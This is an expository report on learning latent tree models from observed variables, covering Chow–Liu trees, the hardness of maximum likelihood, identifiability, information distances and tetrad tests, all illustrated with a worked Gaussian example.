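# Learning latent trees and hidden hierarchies from observed variables

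## Hidden trees and the learning problem

A latent tree model is a probability distribution over variables at the nodes of a tree, some of them observed in the data and the others hidden, or latent. Statisticians use these models when they suspect that a few hidden variables account for the dependence among many observed ones. *A Survey on Latent Tree Models and Applications* (Mourad, Sinoquet and colleagues, 2014) gives human personality and social class as typical hidden variables. Biologists use latent trees to model evolutionary descent, with living species at the tips and extinct ancestors at the internal nodes. Engineers use them to infer the internal links of a computer network from the arrival times of messages at its edges. In each case, the learning problem is to infer the hidden variables, their arrangement, and the strength of each connection from samples of the observed variables.

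### Conditional independence and hidden variables

In a large collection of photographs, each labelled for whether it shows a desk and whether it shows a computer monitor, the two objects tend to appear together because both belong in offices. *Learning Latent Tree Graphical Models* (Choi, Tan and colleagues, 2010) uses this example to motivate a hidden variable for the type of scene.

Some invented numbers make the point exact. Suppose that half the photographs show offices, that a desk appears in 80% of the office pictures and 10% of the rest, that monitors have the same two rates, and that within each type of scene the two objects turn up independently. Over the whole collection 45% of the pictures contain a monitor, but among the pictures with a desk the figure is 72%. Among the office pictures it is 80%, desk or no desk. The desk is informative about the monitor only through the scene,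 and once the scene is known it adds nothing. Desk and monitor are then conditionally independent given the scene, which in symbols reads

$$p(\text{desk}, \text{monitor} \mid \text{scene}) = p(\text{desk} \mid \text{scene})\; p(\text{monitor} \mid \text{scene}).$$

A graphical model expresses such statements as a graph with one node for each variable. Given its neighbours, a variable is independent of every variable it has no edge to. For the photographs, the scene has an edge to each office object, such as the desk, the monitor or a mouse, and the objects have no edges among themselves. If nobody labelled the photographs by scene, the scene is a hidden variable, and it shows up in the data only through the dependence it induces among the objects.

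### The latent tree and its factorisation

A tree is a graph in which exactly one path connects any two nodes. In a latent tree some of the nodes are hidden, and the joint distribution of all the variables, observed and hidden, has a simple product form. To write it down, choose any node as the root and direct every edge away from it, so that each node except the root has one parent. Then

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_M) = p(x_{\text{root}}) \prod_{i \neq \text{root}} p(x_i \mid x_{\text{parent}(i)}).$$

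As Zwiernik (2017), in *Latent tree models*, points out, every choice of root gives the same family of distributions. The arrows are therefore a convenience of notation, and data from the model cannot reveal which end of an edge is the cause. Mourad and colleagues also give an equivalent form with no arrows at all. With E for the set of edges and d_v for the number of edges that meet at node v, it reads

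$$p(x) = \frac{\prod_{\{u,v\} \in E} p(x_u, x_v)}{\prod_{v} p(x_v)^{\,d_v - 1}}.$$

The distributions of each single variable and of each pair joined by an edge determine the joint distribution of all the variables. The data are sampled from the marginal distribution of the observed variables, which is the joint distribution summed over all values of the hidden variables, or integrated if they are continuous.

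Several familiar models are latent trees. A tree with one hidden variable joined to every observed one is a latent class model when the variables are discrete and a one-factor model when they are Gaussian. A chain of hidden variables, each with one observed neighbour, is a hidden Markov model. Mourad and colleagues note that, because of the tree shape, the computation needed to infer a hidden variable from an observation grows only linearly with the number of edges when the parameters are known.

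### A running example with four observed variables

The example that serves for the rest of the report has four observed variables, A, B, C and D, and two hidden ones, h1 and h2. Hidden variable h1 has the observed children A and B, h2 has C and D, and an edge joins h1 to h2. All six variables are Gaussian with mean zero and variance one. With h1 as root, the factorisation is

$$p(a,b,c,d,h_1,h_2) = p(h_1)\,p(a \mid h_1)\,p(b \mid h_1)\,p(h_2 \mid h_1)\,p(c \mid h_2)\,p(d \mid h_2).$$

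Five correlations, one for each edge, complete the model: 0.9 for A–h1, 0.8 for B–h1, 0.9 for C–h2, 0.7 for D–h2 and 0.6 for h1–h2. To simulate data from it, one first draws h1 from a standard normal distribution. A is then 0.9 times h1 plus independent noise of variance 0.19, which gives A a variance of one. B is 0.8 times h1 plus independent noise of variance 0.36, and h2 is 0.6 times h1 plus independent noise of variance 0.64. C and D are generated from h2 in the same way.

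In any Gaussian tree, the correlation between two variables is the product of the edge correlations along the path between them. A and B are connected only through h1, so their covariance is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is also their correlation because both variances are one. The path from A to C passes through both hidden variables, so their correlation has a factor for each edge on that path.

| Pair | Path | Product | Correlation |
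|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | A–h1–B | 0.9 × 0.8 | 0.72 |
| C, D | C–h2–D | 0.9 × 0.7 | 0.63 |
| A, C | A–h1–h2–C | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9 | 0.486 |
| B, C | B–h1–h2–C | 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 | 0.432 |
| A, D | A–h1–h2–D | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 | 0.378 |
| B, D | B–h1–h2–D | 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 | 0.336 |

A learner with unlimited data would get the six correlations in the last column and nothing else useful, because the correlations fully determine a Gaussian distribution whose means and variances are known. From them the learner would have to infer that there are two hidden variables, that A is paired with B and C with D, and that the edges have the strengths given above.

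### Three unknowns

Choi and colleagues separate the task into three problems: how many hidden variables there are, how they connect to each other and to the observed variables, and what parameters describe those connections. The first two problems are discrete. Four observed variables at the tips of a tree can be split into two pairs in three ways, or joined by a single hidden variable in a star, and the number of candidate trees rises very quickly as variables are added. The parameters are continuous, and one can estimate them only after settling, or at least guessing, the number of hidden variables and their connections.

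The three also trade off against each other. Choi and colleagues give an extreme case, in which a single hidden variable with 2^m possible values can reproduce any joint distribution of m binary observed variables by having one value for each possible observation. Such a model fits perfectly but explains nothing, so much of the theory fixes the number of values a hidden variable can take, or makes every variable Gaussian. It also considers only minimal latent trees, which have no redundant hidden nodes.

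### When every variable is observed: the Chow–Liu algorithm

When every variable is observed, the structure problem has a complete and fast solution, which Chow and Liu published in 1968 in *Approximating Discrete Probability Distributions with Dependence Trees*. They approximated a distribution over n discrete variables by a tree-structured one and measured the quality of the approximation by the information lost, now called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Trying every tree is impractical because n variables admit n^(n−2) trees, which is 100 million for n = 10.

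Their solution rests on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another and is zero exactly when the two are independent:

$$I(X_i;X_j) = \sum_{x_i,x_j} p(x_i,x_j)\,\log\frac{p(x_i,x_j)}{p(x_i)\,p(x_j)}.$$

For a given tree T, the best approximation copies the true distribution of every pair that the tree joins. Chow and Liu showed that the information then lost is

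$$\sum_i H(X_i) - H(X_1,\dots,X_n) - \sum_{(i,j)\in T} I(X_i;X_j),$$

where H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. Only the last sum depends on the tree. The best tree is therefore the one whose edges have the largest total mutual information, a maximum-weight spanning tree, and a greedy procedure due to Kruskal finds it:

1. Compute the mutual information of every pair of variables and sort the pairs from largest to smallest.
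2. Go down the list, adding each pair as an edge unless it would close a cycle, and stop when the tree has n − 1 edges.

When the distribution is unknown, the algorithm uses the frequencies observed in samples, and Chow and Liu proved that it then returns the maximum-likelihood tree. Chow and Wagner later showed that if the data come from a tree, the probability that the algorithm recovers it approaches one as the number of samples grows. *Near-Optimal Learning of Tree-Structured Distributions by Chow-Liu* describes this result and later work on how fast the error approaches zero.

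Chow and Liu tried the method on about 19,000 numerals that four department store inventory clerks had written by hand on the job. A scanner reduced each numeral to 96 binary measurements. They fitted one tree per digit on 6,947 of the numerals and tested on the remaining 12,000 or so. The error rate was 0.417%, against 0.901% for a model that treated the measurements as independent. An arbitrary tree, in which each measurement depended on the one before it, had an error rate of 0.829%, so most of the gain came from choosing the right edges.

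For Gaussian variables the mutual information is −½ log(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation, so sorting pairs by squared correlation gives the same tree. In the running example, a learner who did not suspect hidden variables would add A–B (0.72), then C–D (0.63), then A–C (0.486), and stop with the chain B–A–C–D. This is the best tree on the four observed variables, but it gets the other three correlations wrong. Multiplying along the chain gives 0.350 instead of 0.432 for B and C, 0.306 instead of 0.378 for A and D, and 0.220 instead of 0.336 for B and D. The loss of information is small, about 0.015 natural units per sample, but more data will not remove it. The chain does keep A next to B and C next to D, and Chow–Liu grouping, a later method for latent trees, uses this.

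### Why hidden nodes make the problem hard

Chow and Liu's argument depends on the log-likelihood splitting into one term per edge, so that each term can be maximised separately from the observed frequencies. With hidden variables, the likelihood of an observation is a sum over all their possible values, and the logarithm of that sum does not split, so changing the strength of one edge alters the best value for the others. Worse, we cannot compute the mutual information between A and h1 from data in which h1 never appears, so Kruskal's algorithm has no weights to sort.

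The usual workaround is expectation-maximisation (EM), which fills in the hidden values using the current parameters, refits the parameters as though those values were data, and repeats. Each round never lowers the likelihood. But even when the tree is already known, the procedure may settle on a local maximum, and Zwiernik warns that it becomes unstable when the correlations are weak.

When the tree is unknown, finding the maximum-likelihood tree is NP-hard. An algorithm that always solved this problem in polynomial time would also solve a huge class of problems for which no fast method is known. Roch proved this in 2006 in *A Short Proof that Phylogenetic Tree Reconstruction by Maximum Likelihood is Hard*, using the simplest model in evolutionary biology. Every variable is binary, the root is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each edge flips the value with its own probability of at most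 one half.

The proof links likelihood to parsimony. A tree's parsimony score is the smallest number of flips that can explain the data at its tips, and finding a tree with even a nearly minimal score was already known to be NP-hard. Roch adds many extra observations in which every tip is 0. To make those probable, the fitted flip probabilities must be tiny, so each flip that the original data require reduces the likelihood by roughly the same large factor. The maximum-likelihood tree must therefore have a nearly minimal parsimony score, and a fast algorithm for finding it would also solve the NP-hard parsimony problem. Tuffley and Steel had found this link earlier, but their argument needed exponentially many extra observations, too many for a hardness proof, while Roch's needs only polynomially many. The same argument shows that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can approximate the optimal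 log-likelihood to within some fixed factor close to one. Chor and Tuller independently proved that finding the maximum-likelihood tree is NP-hard.

Choi and colleagues cite the theorem for latent trees in general, but Roch's proof concerns binary variables, not Gaussian ones, so it does not strictly cover the running example. The theorem is also a worst-case result. The proof uses contrived data, so an algorithm may still do well on samples that actually come from a latent tree. Biologists do search for maximum-likelihood trees in practice, and *Phase transition in the sample complexity of likelihood-based phylogeny inference* (2015) describes good heuristics for the search as the standard approach in large analyses.

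Roch's proof also lets the tree vary, so it does not settle how hard it is to fit the parameters when the tree is fixed. Foroughmand-Araabi and Goliaei (2026) study that problem for the same binary model in *Small Maximum Likelihood on Fixed Cavender–Farris–Neyman Trees*. The likelihood is easy to compute for given flip probabilities, but the best probabilities are hard to find because all the observations share them. They give a polynomial-time algorithm that comes within any chosen percentage of the optimal negative log-likelihood. The exponent of that polynomial grows exponentially as the tolerance shrinks, so the guarantee is of theoretical interest only. They also show that a scheme whose running time was polynomial in the accuracy as well would imply RP = NP, the implausible result that randomised algorithms could quickly solve every problem in NP.

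### Where the idea came from

The simplest latent trees are much older than the general theory. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single general ability explained the correlations among pupils' marks in different subjects. His model would now be called a Gaussian tree with one hidden node. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld's latent class model also used a single hidden variable, but for categorical answers to questionnaires, and his 1968 book with Neil Henry became the standard reference. Trees with many hidden nodes came from evolutionary biology. Roch credits Edwards and Cavalli-Sforza, Neyman, and Felsenstein with bringing maximum likelihood to that field, in work from the 1960s to the early 1980s.

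The computer scientist Judea Pearl came to the subject from artificial intelligence, asking whether a program could discover hidden causes from observations alone. In *Learning Hidden Causes from Empirical Data* (1985), he showed that if data come from a tree of binary variables with only the tips observed, the dependence between pairs of tips is enough to recover the whole structure and the strength of every edge, in time proportional to n log n for n tips. Two years later, *Structuring Causal Tree Models with Continuous Variables* extended the result to jointly Gaussian variables, under less restrictive conditions. Neither result requires maximising a likelihood, so the hardness proof does not rule out this approach. Sampling error is a problem, however, because Pearl's procedure assumes exact knowledge of the pairwise dependence. Choi and colleagues report that the version in his 1988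 book performs poorly when only samples are available.

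## When the observed data determine the tree

To recover the running example from its six correlations, a learner needs some assurance that no other tree or set of edge strengths produces them. A model is identifiable when different parameters always give different distributions of the observed variables. No latent tree model strictly meets this definition because, as Zwiernik points out, swapping the labels of a hidden variable's values changes the parameters but not the distribution of the data. He therefore works with a weaker property, generic identifiability, which requires only that finitely many parameter settings give the same distribution, except at settings that a random draw would hit with probability zero.

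### Redundant hidden nodes

Different trees can produce the same observed correlations. In the running example, we can insert a third hidden variable, h3, on the edge between h1 and h2, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.8 on the two new edges. Their product is 0.6, the correlation on the old edge, so all six observed correlations stay the same. Any other pair of correlations with a product of 0.6 would also work, and no amount of observed data could distinguish between these pairs.

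Summing out h3 shows why this happens. Only two factors of the joint distribution contain h3, so

$$\sum_{h_3} p(h_1)\,p(h_3 \mid h_1)\,p(h_2 \mid h_3) = p(h_1)\,p(h_2 \mid h_1),$$

with an integral in place of the sum for Gaussian variables. What remains is a single edge between h1 and h2. A hidden node with only one neighbour disappears altogether, because its conditional probabilities sum to one. A hidden node with three neighbours is different: summing it out leaves a function of three variables, which in general no tree on those three nodes alone can reproduce.

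Choi and colleagues, following Pearl, rule out redundant nodes with two conditions:

1. Each hidden node has at least three neighbours.
2. No edge joins two variables that are independent or perfectly dependent.

If the variables at the ends of an edge were independent, the tree would be two separate trees. If they were perfectly dependent, they would be copies of each other and one node could replace both. A tree that satisfies both conditions is minimal, and any latent tree reduces to a minimal one. For Gaussian variables, and for discrete variables that all have the same number of values, Zwiernik states that the two conditions hold exactly when no latent tree model with fewer parameters gives the same family of observed distributions.

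The first condition also limits the number of hidden variables. Counting edges shows that a minimal tree with m observed variables has at most m − 2 hidden ones. The running example reaches this limit, with four observed variables and two hidden ones.

*RAMP* (2026), a paper on nonlinear tree models, distinguishes hidden nodes by how they group the observed variables. Removing a hidden node breaks the tree into pieces, and the observed variables in each piece form a group. Removing h1 leaves the groups {A}, {B} and {C, D}, while removing h2 leaves {A, B}, {C} and {D}. The paper assumes that for any two hidden nodes, some pair of observed variables is in the same group for the first node but in different groups for the second. The superfluous h3 fails this condition when compared with h1. Its groups are {A, B} and {C, D}, so it doesn't separate C and D, the only pair that h1 groups together.

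### Three observed variables

The smallest minimal tree with a hidden node has three observed variables around one hidden variable h. If all four are Gaussian, each observed correlation is the product of two edge correlations: ρ₁₂ = ρ₁ρ₂, ρ₁₃ = ρ₁ρ₃ and ρ₂₃ = ρ₂ρ₃, where ρᵢ is the correlation of variable i with h. Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives

$$\rho_1^2 = \frac{\rho_{12}\,\rho_{13}}{\rho_{23}}.$$

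In a larger tree, the same formula applies to any three tips, because the paths among them meet at exactly one node. For A, B and C in the running example, that node is h1, and the squared correlation between A and h1 is 0.72 × 0.486 / 0.432 = 0.81. The square root is 0.9, the strength used to generate A from h1, so the learner has recovered the strength of an edge to a hidden variable from observed correlations alone.

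### Why pairwise distributions fix the structure

Pearl showed that if the observed distribution comes from a latent tree, it comes from a minimal one that is unique except for the names of the hidden variables and their values. The distributions of pairs of observed variables are enough to determine its structure.

*Structuring Causal Tree Models with Continuous Variables* outlines why the observed data can determine the tree when the variables are Gaussian. Two groups of three tips whose paths meet at the same hidden node must give the same correlation between that node and any tip they share. The table gives the formula's result for every group of three that contains A.

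| Three tips | Squared correlation of A with the meeting point | Correlation | Meeting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.72 × 0.486 / 0.432 = 0.81 | 0.9 | h1 |
| A, B, D | 0.72 × 0.378 / 0.336 = 0.81 | 0.9 | h1 |
| A, C, D | 0.486 × 0.378 / 0.63 = 0.2916 | 0.54 | h2 |

The three values are not all equal, as they would be with a single hidden variable, so there must be two, the most that a minimal tree on four variables allows. The values agree for the groups that contain both A and B, so A and B attach to one hidden node and C and D to the other. If A shared a hidden node with C, the values for A, B, C and A, C, D would agree instead. A has correlation 0.9 with h1 and 0.54 with h2, so the correlation along the remaining edge, between h1 and h2, is 0.54 / 0.9 = 0.6.

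For more than four tips, the learner repeats the comparison on groups of four. Two tips share a hidden parent exactly when no group of four splits them into different pairs. The learner replaces each set of tips that share a parent with that parent, which gives a smaller tree, and repeats the step until it has rebuilt the whole tree.

In a Gaussian tree, the pairwise correlations also fix the strength of every edge, up to sign. For discrete variables, they fix the structure but not all the probabilities. For example, a binary hidden variable with three binary children has seven parameters, but the children's pairwise distributions supply only six independent numbers. Zwiernik cites a theorem that the distributions of triples generically determine the probabilities when all variables have the same number of values.

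### What stays undetermined

The free choice of root follows from the definition of conditional probability:

$$p(h_1)\,p(h_2 \mid h_1) = p(h_1,h_2) = p(h_2)\,p(h_1 \mid h_2),$$

so the root can move along any edge without changing the joint distribution. In the running example, one could just as well generate h2 first and make h1 equal to 0.6 times h2 plus independent noise. Even data on the hidden variables would not single out a root. Biologists do root their trees, but they use outside knowledge: they add a species that they already know to be a distant relative of all the others, an outgroup, and place the root where it attaches.

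The sign of a hidden variable is arbitrary too. Replacing h1 by −h1 reverses the correlations on its three edges, but every path through h1 uses exactly two of those edges, so the observed correlations do not change. The running example has two hidden variables, so it has four equivalent versions. *Implicit inequality constraints in a binary tree model* (Zwiernik and Smith, 2009) gives the same count for trees of binary variables, where swapping the values 0 and 1 replaces changing the sign. A tree with k hidden variables has 2^k equivalent labellings whenever the parameters are otherwise determined. The mean and variance of a Gaussian hidden variable are also free, and most authors set them to zero and one.

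None of this affects predictions about the observed variables, but it limits interpretation, because "high" and "low" values of a hidden variable have meaning only in relation to its neighbours.

### Limiting the number of hidden states

Uniqueness also requires limiting how much information a hidden variable can carry. Without a limit, a single hidden variable could have one state for each of the 2^m patterns of m binary observed variables, and it would fit any distribution over them, including one that came from a tree with several hidden nodes. Each state fixes every observed value, so the observed variables are conditionally independent given the state.

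With m binary observed variables, a single hidden variable can fit any distribution if it has half as many states as the observed variables have joint patterns. Each state represents one pattern of the first m − 1 variables, and the last variable has whatever conditional distribution the data require. For four binary variables, eight states are enough. Zwiernik states the general bound that a model with one hidden variable can exclude some distributions only if it has fewer hidden states than the product of the numbers of values each observed variable can take, divided by the largest of those numbers.

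A similar bound applies to each hidden node of a larger discrete tree, with its neighbours in place of the observed variables. A node that violates it has more states than it needs, and a model with fewer parameters would give the same distribution over the observed variables. A tree can satisfy the bound and still be redundant, and Zwiernik writes that no necessary and sufficient conditions for avoiding redundancy are known in general. If every variable has the same number of states, the bound holds whenever each hidden node has at least three neighbours, which is one reason theorists often assume equal state counts. In the Gaussian case, the corresponding restriction is that each hidden variable is a single number, not a vector.

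The result also depends on restricting the graph to a tree. *On Theoretical Identifiability of Discrete Latent Causal Graphical Models* (Lee and Gu, 2025) covers a wider class, in which observed variables can have several binary hidden parents. In that class, every hidden variable needs at least three observed children for the observed data to determine the graph, and h1 in the running example has only two.

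### Correlations that no hidden variable can explain

A star with three observed variables cannot fit every set of three observed correlations, even though it has three edge correlations. Suppose variable 1 has correlation 0.8 with variables 2 and 3, while the correlation between 2 and 3 is 0.3. This is a valid correlation matrix, with a positive determinant of 0.014, so Gaussian variables with these correlations exist. But no star fits them, because the formula gives a squared correlation between variable 1 and the hidden variable of 0.8 × 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.13, and a squared correlation cannot exceed one.

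If variable 1 is connected to the others only through h, then h must have a correlation of at least 0.8 with both variables 2 and 3, since the edge from 1 to h can only weaken the dependence. Variables 2 and 3 would then have a correlation of at least 0.64, far above 0.3. Adding more hidden variables would not help, because any three tips of a tree meet at a single node.

In general, three nonzero correlations are compatible with a Gaussian hidden variable exactly when

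$$\rho_{12}\,\rho_{13}\,\rho_{23} > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad |\rho_{ij}\,\rho_{ik}| \le |\rho_{jk}| \ \text{ for each choice of } i.$$

The condition on the product keeps the squared edge correlations positive, and the others keep them at or below one. The 1987 Gaussian paper gave these inequalities for three variables. *The correlation space of Gaussian latent tree models* (Shiers, Zwiernik and colleagues, 2015) extended them to a complete description for any tree. A correlation matrix without zeros fits a given tree if and only if every three tips satisfy the inequalities and every four tips satisfy a further condition on products of correlations. That condition includes an equality, as one would expect from the running example, where five edges have to produce six correlations.

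Shiers and colleagues also calculated that only 2/π², about a fifth, of all valid correlation matrices for three variables, measured by volume, satisfy the inequalities for a single hidden variable. The correlations must obey the same constraints without the Gaussian assumption if each variable in the tree is a linear function of its parent plus independent noise of finite variance. *Algebraic tests of general Gaussian latent tree models* (2018) describes how an inequality can become an equality when some observed variables are inside the tree instead of at its tips. For example, if q lies on the path from p to r, the correlation of p and r must equal the correlation of p and q times the correlation of q and r.

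The limits are stricter for binary variables. Zwiernik and Smith found that distributions of three binary variables with one binary hidden parent fill only about 8% of the space of possible distributions, although the model has as many parameters as that space has dimensions. Some of the inequalities that a distribution must satisfy to fit the model involve all three variables at once, so checking pairwise correlations can miss a violation. The 8% is a share of volume, so it doesn't measure how often real data sets fit the model. When a researcher picks variables because they seem to measure the same thing, their distribution should satisfy the inequalities more often than a randomly chosen one would.

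Zwiernik and Smith show what may happen when data violate the tree's constraints. In their example of 10,000 observations of three binary variables, the correlations are about −0.22, 0.26 and 0.39, so their product is negative, which the tree does not allow. They ran EM repeatedly from random starting points and found four separate maxima, or two after allowing for label swapping. At the better one, the hidden variable is an exact copy of the second observed variable with its labels reversed. At the other, one hidden state never produces the value 1 of the first variable. Both solutions lie on the edge of the permitted parameter range. More data would not help, because the problem is the tree's poor fit rather than sampling noise.

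### Near the boundary

Even when the data come from a minimal tree, recovery becomes fragile as an edge approaches independence or perfect dependence. Suppose the correlation between h1 and h2 is zero. The pattern of zeros still shows that A belongs with B and C with D. But the data now determine only the product of the two correlations on the edges from h1 to A and B. That product is 0.72, so 0.9 and 0.8 fit no better than 0.96 and 0.75. Drton, Lin and colleagues (2014), in *Marginal likelihood and model selection for Gaussian latent tree and forest models*, describe the same problem for a star with three observed variables. When the correlations are nonzero, exactly two parameter settings fit, and they differ only in sign. When all three correlations are zero, the settings that fit form three line segments that cross at a point. At such settings the likelihood is flat in some directions,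 and the usual large-sample approximations no longer hold.

A weak edge causes nearly as much trouble. If the correlation between h1 and h2 is 0.05, the correlation of A with C is 0.0405 and that of B with C is 0.036. The formula still returns 0.81 from these exact values. But with 10,000 samples, an error of 0.01 is typical for a correlation as weak as that of B with C. If the estimate is too high by that amount, the formula gives a squared correlation of 0.63 between A and h1. If it is too low, the formula gives 1.12, which is impossible. In the original example, the same error would move the result only between 0.79 and 0.83.

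Edges near perfect dependence cause a different problem, because a small estimation error can produce an impossible value. If the correlation between A and h1 were 0.99, the true squared correlation would be 0.98, and estimating the correlation between B and C as 0.42 instead of 0.432 would push the estimated squared correlation above one. The implied noise variance of A would then be negative. Factor analysts call this a Heywood case, after a 1931 paper, and *Maximum softly penalised likelihood in factor analysis* (2025) describes it as a frequent result of maximum-likelihood fitting. The 2025 paper cites a simulation study in which Heywood cases inflated the standard errors of the estimated edge strengths, and it lists prior distributions on the parameters as a common remedy. An analyst cannot determine from a Heywood case alone whether the model is wrong or the impossible value is due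 to sampling error.

When the nearly perfect edge joins two hidden variables, a learner may recover the wrong structure. If the correlation between h1 and h2 is 0.98, A's correlation with the meeting point would be 0.9 for the group A, B, C and 0.882 for the group A, C, D. The learner has to detect that difference of 0.018 to know that there are two hidden variables and not one.

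## Measuring distances between variables and testing groups of four

Multiplying and dividing correlations was enough to recover the running example, but logarithms are easier to work with in larger trees. The correlation between two variables is the product of the correlations along the edges of the path between them, so its logarithm is a sum over those edges, which lets us assign each edge a length.

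### Distances that add along a path

For Gaussian variables, the information distance between variables i and j is

$$d_{ij} = -\log|\rho_{ij}|.$$

The distance is zero for perfectly dependent variables and grows without limit as the correlation approaches zero. In the running example, A and B are 0.329 apart, while B and D, the least correlated pair, are 1.091 apart.

To see that these distances add, take a variable k on the path between i and j, and scale all three to mean zero and variance one. Given X_k, the variables X_i and X_j are independent, with expected values ρ_ik X_k and ρ_kj X_k. Therefore

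$$\rho_{ij} = E[X_iX_j] = E\big[E[X_i\mid X_k]\,E[X_j\mid X_k]\big] = \rho_{ik}\,\rho_{kj}\,E[X_k^2] = \rho_{ik}\,\rho_{kj},$$

and taking logarithms gives d_ij = d_ik + d_kj. Repeating the step at every node on the path splits the distance into edge lengths. From B to D these are 0.223, 0.511 and 0.357, which add up to 1.091.

For discrete variables that all have the same number of values, Choi and colleagues use a formula that Lake published in 1994. Let J^{ij} be the table of joint probabilities of variables i and j, written as a matrix, and let M^i be the diagonal matrix of the probabilities of i alone. The distance is

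$$d_{ij} = -\log\frac{|\det J^{ij}|}{\sqrt{\det M^i\,\det M^j}}.$$

This distance is additive for much the same reason. If k lies between i and j, conditional independence gives J^{ij} = J^{ik}(M^k)^{-1}J^{kj}. The determinant of a product is the product of the determinants, and the factors of det M^k cancel. For binary variables, the formula reduces to minus the logarithm of the absolute correlation. In the invented collection of photographs, desk and monitor are each 0.352 from scene and 0.703 from each other, which is the sum up to rounding. When the variables have three or more values, many different tables give the same distance.

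Mutual information, the edge weight in the Chow–Liu algorithm, may look like a natural alternative, but it does not add. In the running example it is 0.830 between A and h1 and 0.511 between h1 and B, yet only 0.365 between A and B. Each further step along a path loses information, so mutual information falls as the path gets longer, whereas a distance has to rise. For Gaussian variables, the earlier formula for mutual information becomes

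$$I = -\tfrac12\log\left(1-e^{-2d}\right),$$

so both measures still rank the pairs from closest to farthest in the same order. Choi and colleagues warn that for general discrete variables even the order can differ.

### The four-point condition

A learner can estimate distances only between observed variables, so it has to identify the tree from those distances alone. Buneman proved in 1974 that a condition on the distances makes this possible. Four variables can be split into two pairs in three ways, and adding the distances within the two pairs gives one sum for each way. As Shiers and colleagues state the theorem, a set of distances comes from a tree exactly when, for every four variables, two of the three sums are equal and the third is no larger. If the same variable may appear twice in a group of four, the condition also implies the triangle inequality. When the condition holds, the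 tree is unique unless some edge has length zero.

| Pairs | Sum of distances | Product of correlations |
|---|---|---|
| AB and CD | 0.791 | 0.72 × 0.63 = 0.4536 |
| AC and BD | 1.812 | 0.486 × 0.336 = 0.1633 |
| AD and BC | 1.812 | 0.378 × 0.432 = 0.1633 |

The smallest sum identifies the split, here AB against CD. The paths from A to B and from C to D don't use the edge between h1 and h2, but both paths in each of the other two pairings do. The difference between the sums, 1.022, is therefore twice the length of that edge.

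The last column expresses the same condition without logarithms. Each product is the exponential of minus the corresponding sum, so for positive correlations the four-point condition becomes

$$\rho_{AC}\,\rho_{BD} = \rho_{AD}\,\rho_{BC} \le \rho_{AB}\,\rho_{CD}.$$

This equality is the tetrad constraint, which goes back to Spearman's work on general ability. It holds for covariances as well as correlations, because each product contains every variable once, so switching to covariances multiplies both sides by the same four standard deviations. Distances ignore signs, but the earlier requirement that any three correlations have a positive product ensures that both sides of the tetrad also have the same sign. The ratio of the smaller product to the larger is 0.1633 / 0.4536 = 0.36, which is the squared correlation between h1 and h2.

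### When all three products agree

*Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables* (2012) notes that none, one or all three of the possible equalities hold, because any two imply the third. If none holds, no Gaussian latent tree fits. If exactly one holds and the remaining product is larger than the two equal ones, the four variables split into two pairs. If all three hold and the products are not zero, no edge separates one pair from the other, so the paths among the four variables meet at a single node.

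That node does not have to be the parent of all four. Suppose we attach an observed variable E to h1 in the running example, with a correlation of 0.7. For A, B, C and E, all three products are 0.272, although C is a child of h2. The path from C to h1 behaves like a single edge, so algorithms that cluster variables by their tetrads have to compare several groups of four before they can assign a common parent. The node where the paths meet may also be one of the four observed variables. If one variable is independent of the other three, all three products are zero, and their equality gives no information about the tree.

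Like the other constraints on correlations, the tetrad constraint depends on linear relationships. Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A generalized tetrad constraint for testing conditional independence given a latent variable*, give a counterexample with one hidden variable U and four observed ones, two of which also depend on U². If U and the noise terms are standard normal, with coefficients of 1 on U and 0.5 on U², the covariance between the two variables that depend on U² is 1.5 and every other covariance is 1, so the three tetrad products are 1.5, 1 and 1. A learner relying on the tetrads would split the observed variables into two pairs and infer a second hidden variable that does not exist.

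Ying and colleagues also propose a replacement. They transform two of the variables so that the hidden variable affects their averages in the same way as it affects the average of a third. If a single hidden variable explains all the dependence, the three averages must be equal at every value of the fourth variable. The test requires that suitable transformations exist and are unique. They applied it to scores on four tests of spatial ability and to survey answers about four kinds of dishonest behaviour, and concluded that the data support one common factor in each case. However, the condition is necessary but not sufficient, so passing the test does not rule out other explanations.

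### Why long distances are unreliable

With n samples, the learner has only estimated correlations. The standard error of a Gaussian sample correlation r is roughly (1 − r²)/√n. The slope of log r is 1/r, so the standard error of the estimated distance is approximately

$$\frac{1-r^2}{r\sqrt{n}}.$$

| Pair | Correlation | Distance | Standard error at n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
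| C, D | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| A, C | 0.486 | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| B, C | 0.432 | 0.84 | 0.19 |
| A, D | 0.378 | 0.97 | 0.23 |
| B, D | 0.336 | 1.09 | 0.26 |

B and D are about three times as far apart as A and B, but the error is four times as large, so matching the error for A and B would take about 16 times as many samples. Substituting r = e^{−d} turns the formula into (e^d − e^{−d})/√n, which grows exponentially with distance. The standard error for two variables 3 units apart, with a correlation of 0.05, is 2 at n = 100. The approximation is no longer accurate at that point, because the sample correlation may well be zero or have the wrong sign.

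The practical rule is to build the tree from short distances wherever possible. Choi and colleagues ignore any comparison that involves an estimated distance above a cutoff. In their simulations, the cutoff grows with the logarithm of the sample size n. This seems reasonable because, by the formula, the longest usable distance grows like half the logarithm of n when the largest tolerable error is fixed. If the cutoff is too low, too few comparisons remain to place every variable.

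### Testing a tetrad on samples

Sample products are almost never exactly equal, even when the true ones are. A learner who is sure that four variables split into two pairs can choose the split with the largest product. But this rule always returns a split, even for a star, so distinguishing one hidden variable from two requires a test.

The usual test divides the sample tetrad difference by its standard error and compares the result with a standard normal distribution. Drton, Massam and Olkin (2008), in *Moments of minors of Wishart matrices*, credit Wishart with working out the necessary variance in 1928, and extend his result to larger determinants. An attraction of the approach, they note, is that it avoids maximising the complicated likelihood of a hidden variable model. For the difference between AC × BD and AD × BC, the variance formula that Kummerfeld, Lim and Shi (2022), in *Data-driven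 Automated Negative Control Estimation (DANCE)*, give is

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n-2}\left(\frac{n+1}{n-1}\,D_{AB}\,D_{CD} - D_{ABCD}\right),$$

where each D is the determinant of the sample covariance matrix of the variables in its subscript. At the 5% level, the analyst rejects the equality when the standardised difference is beyond ±1.96.

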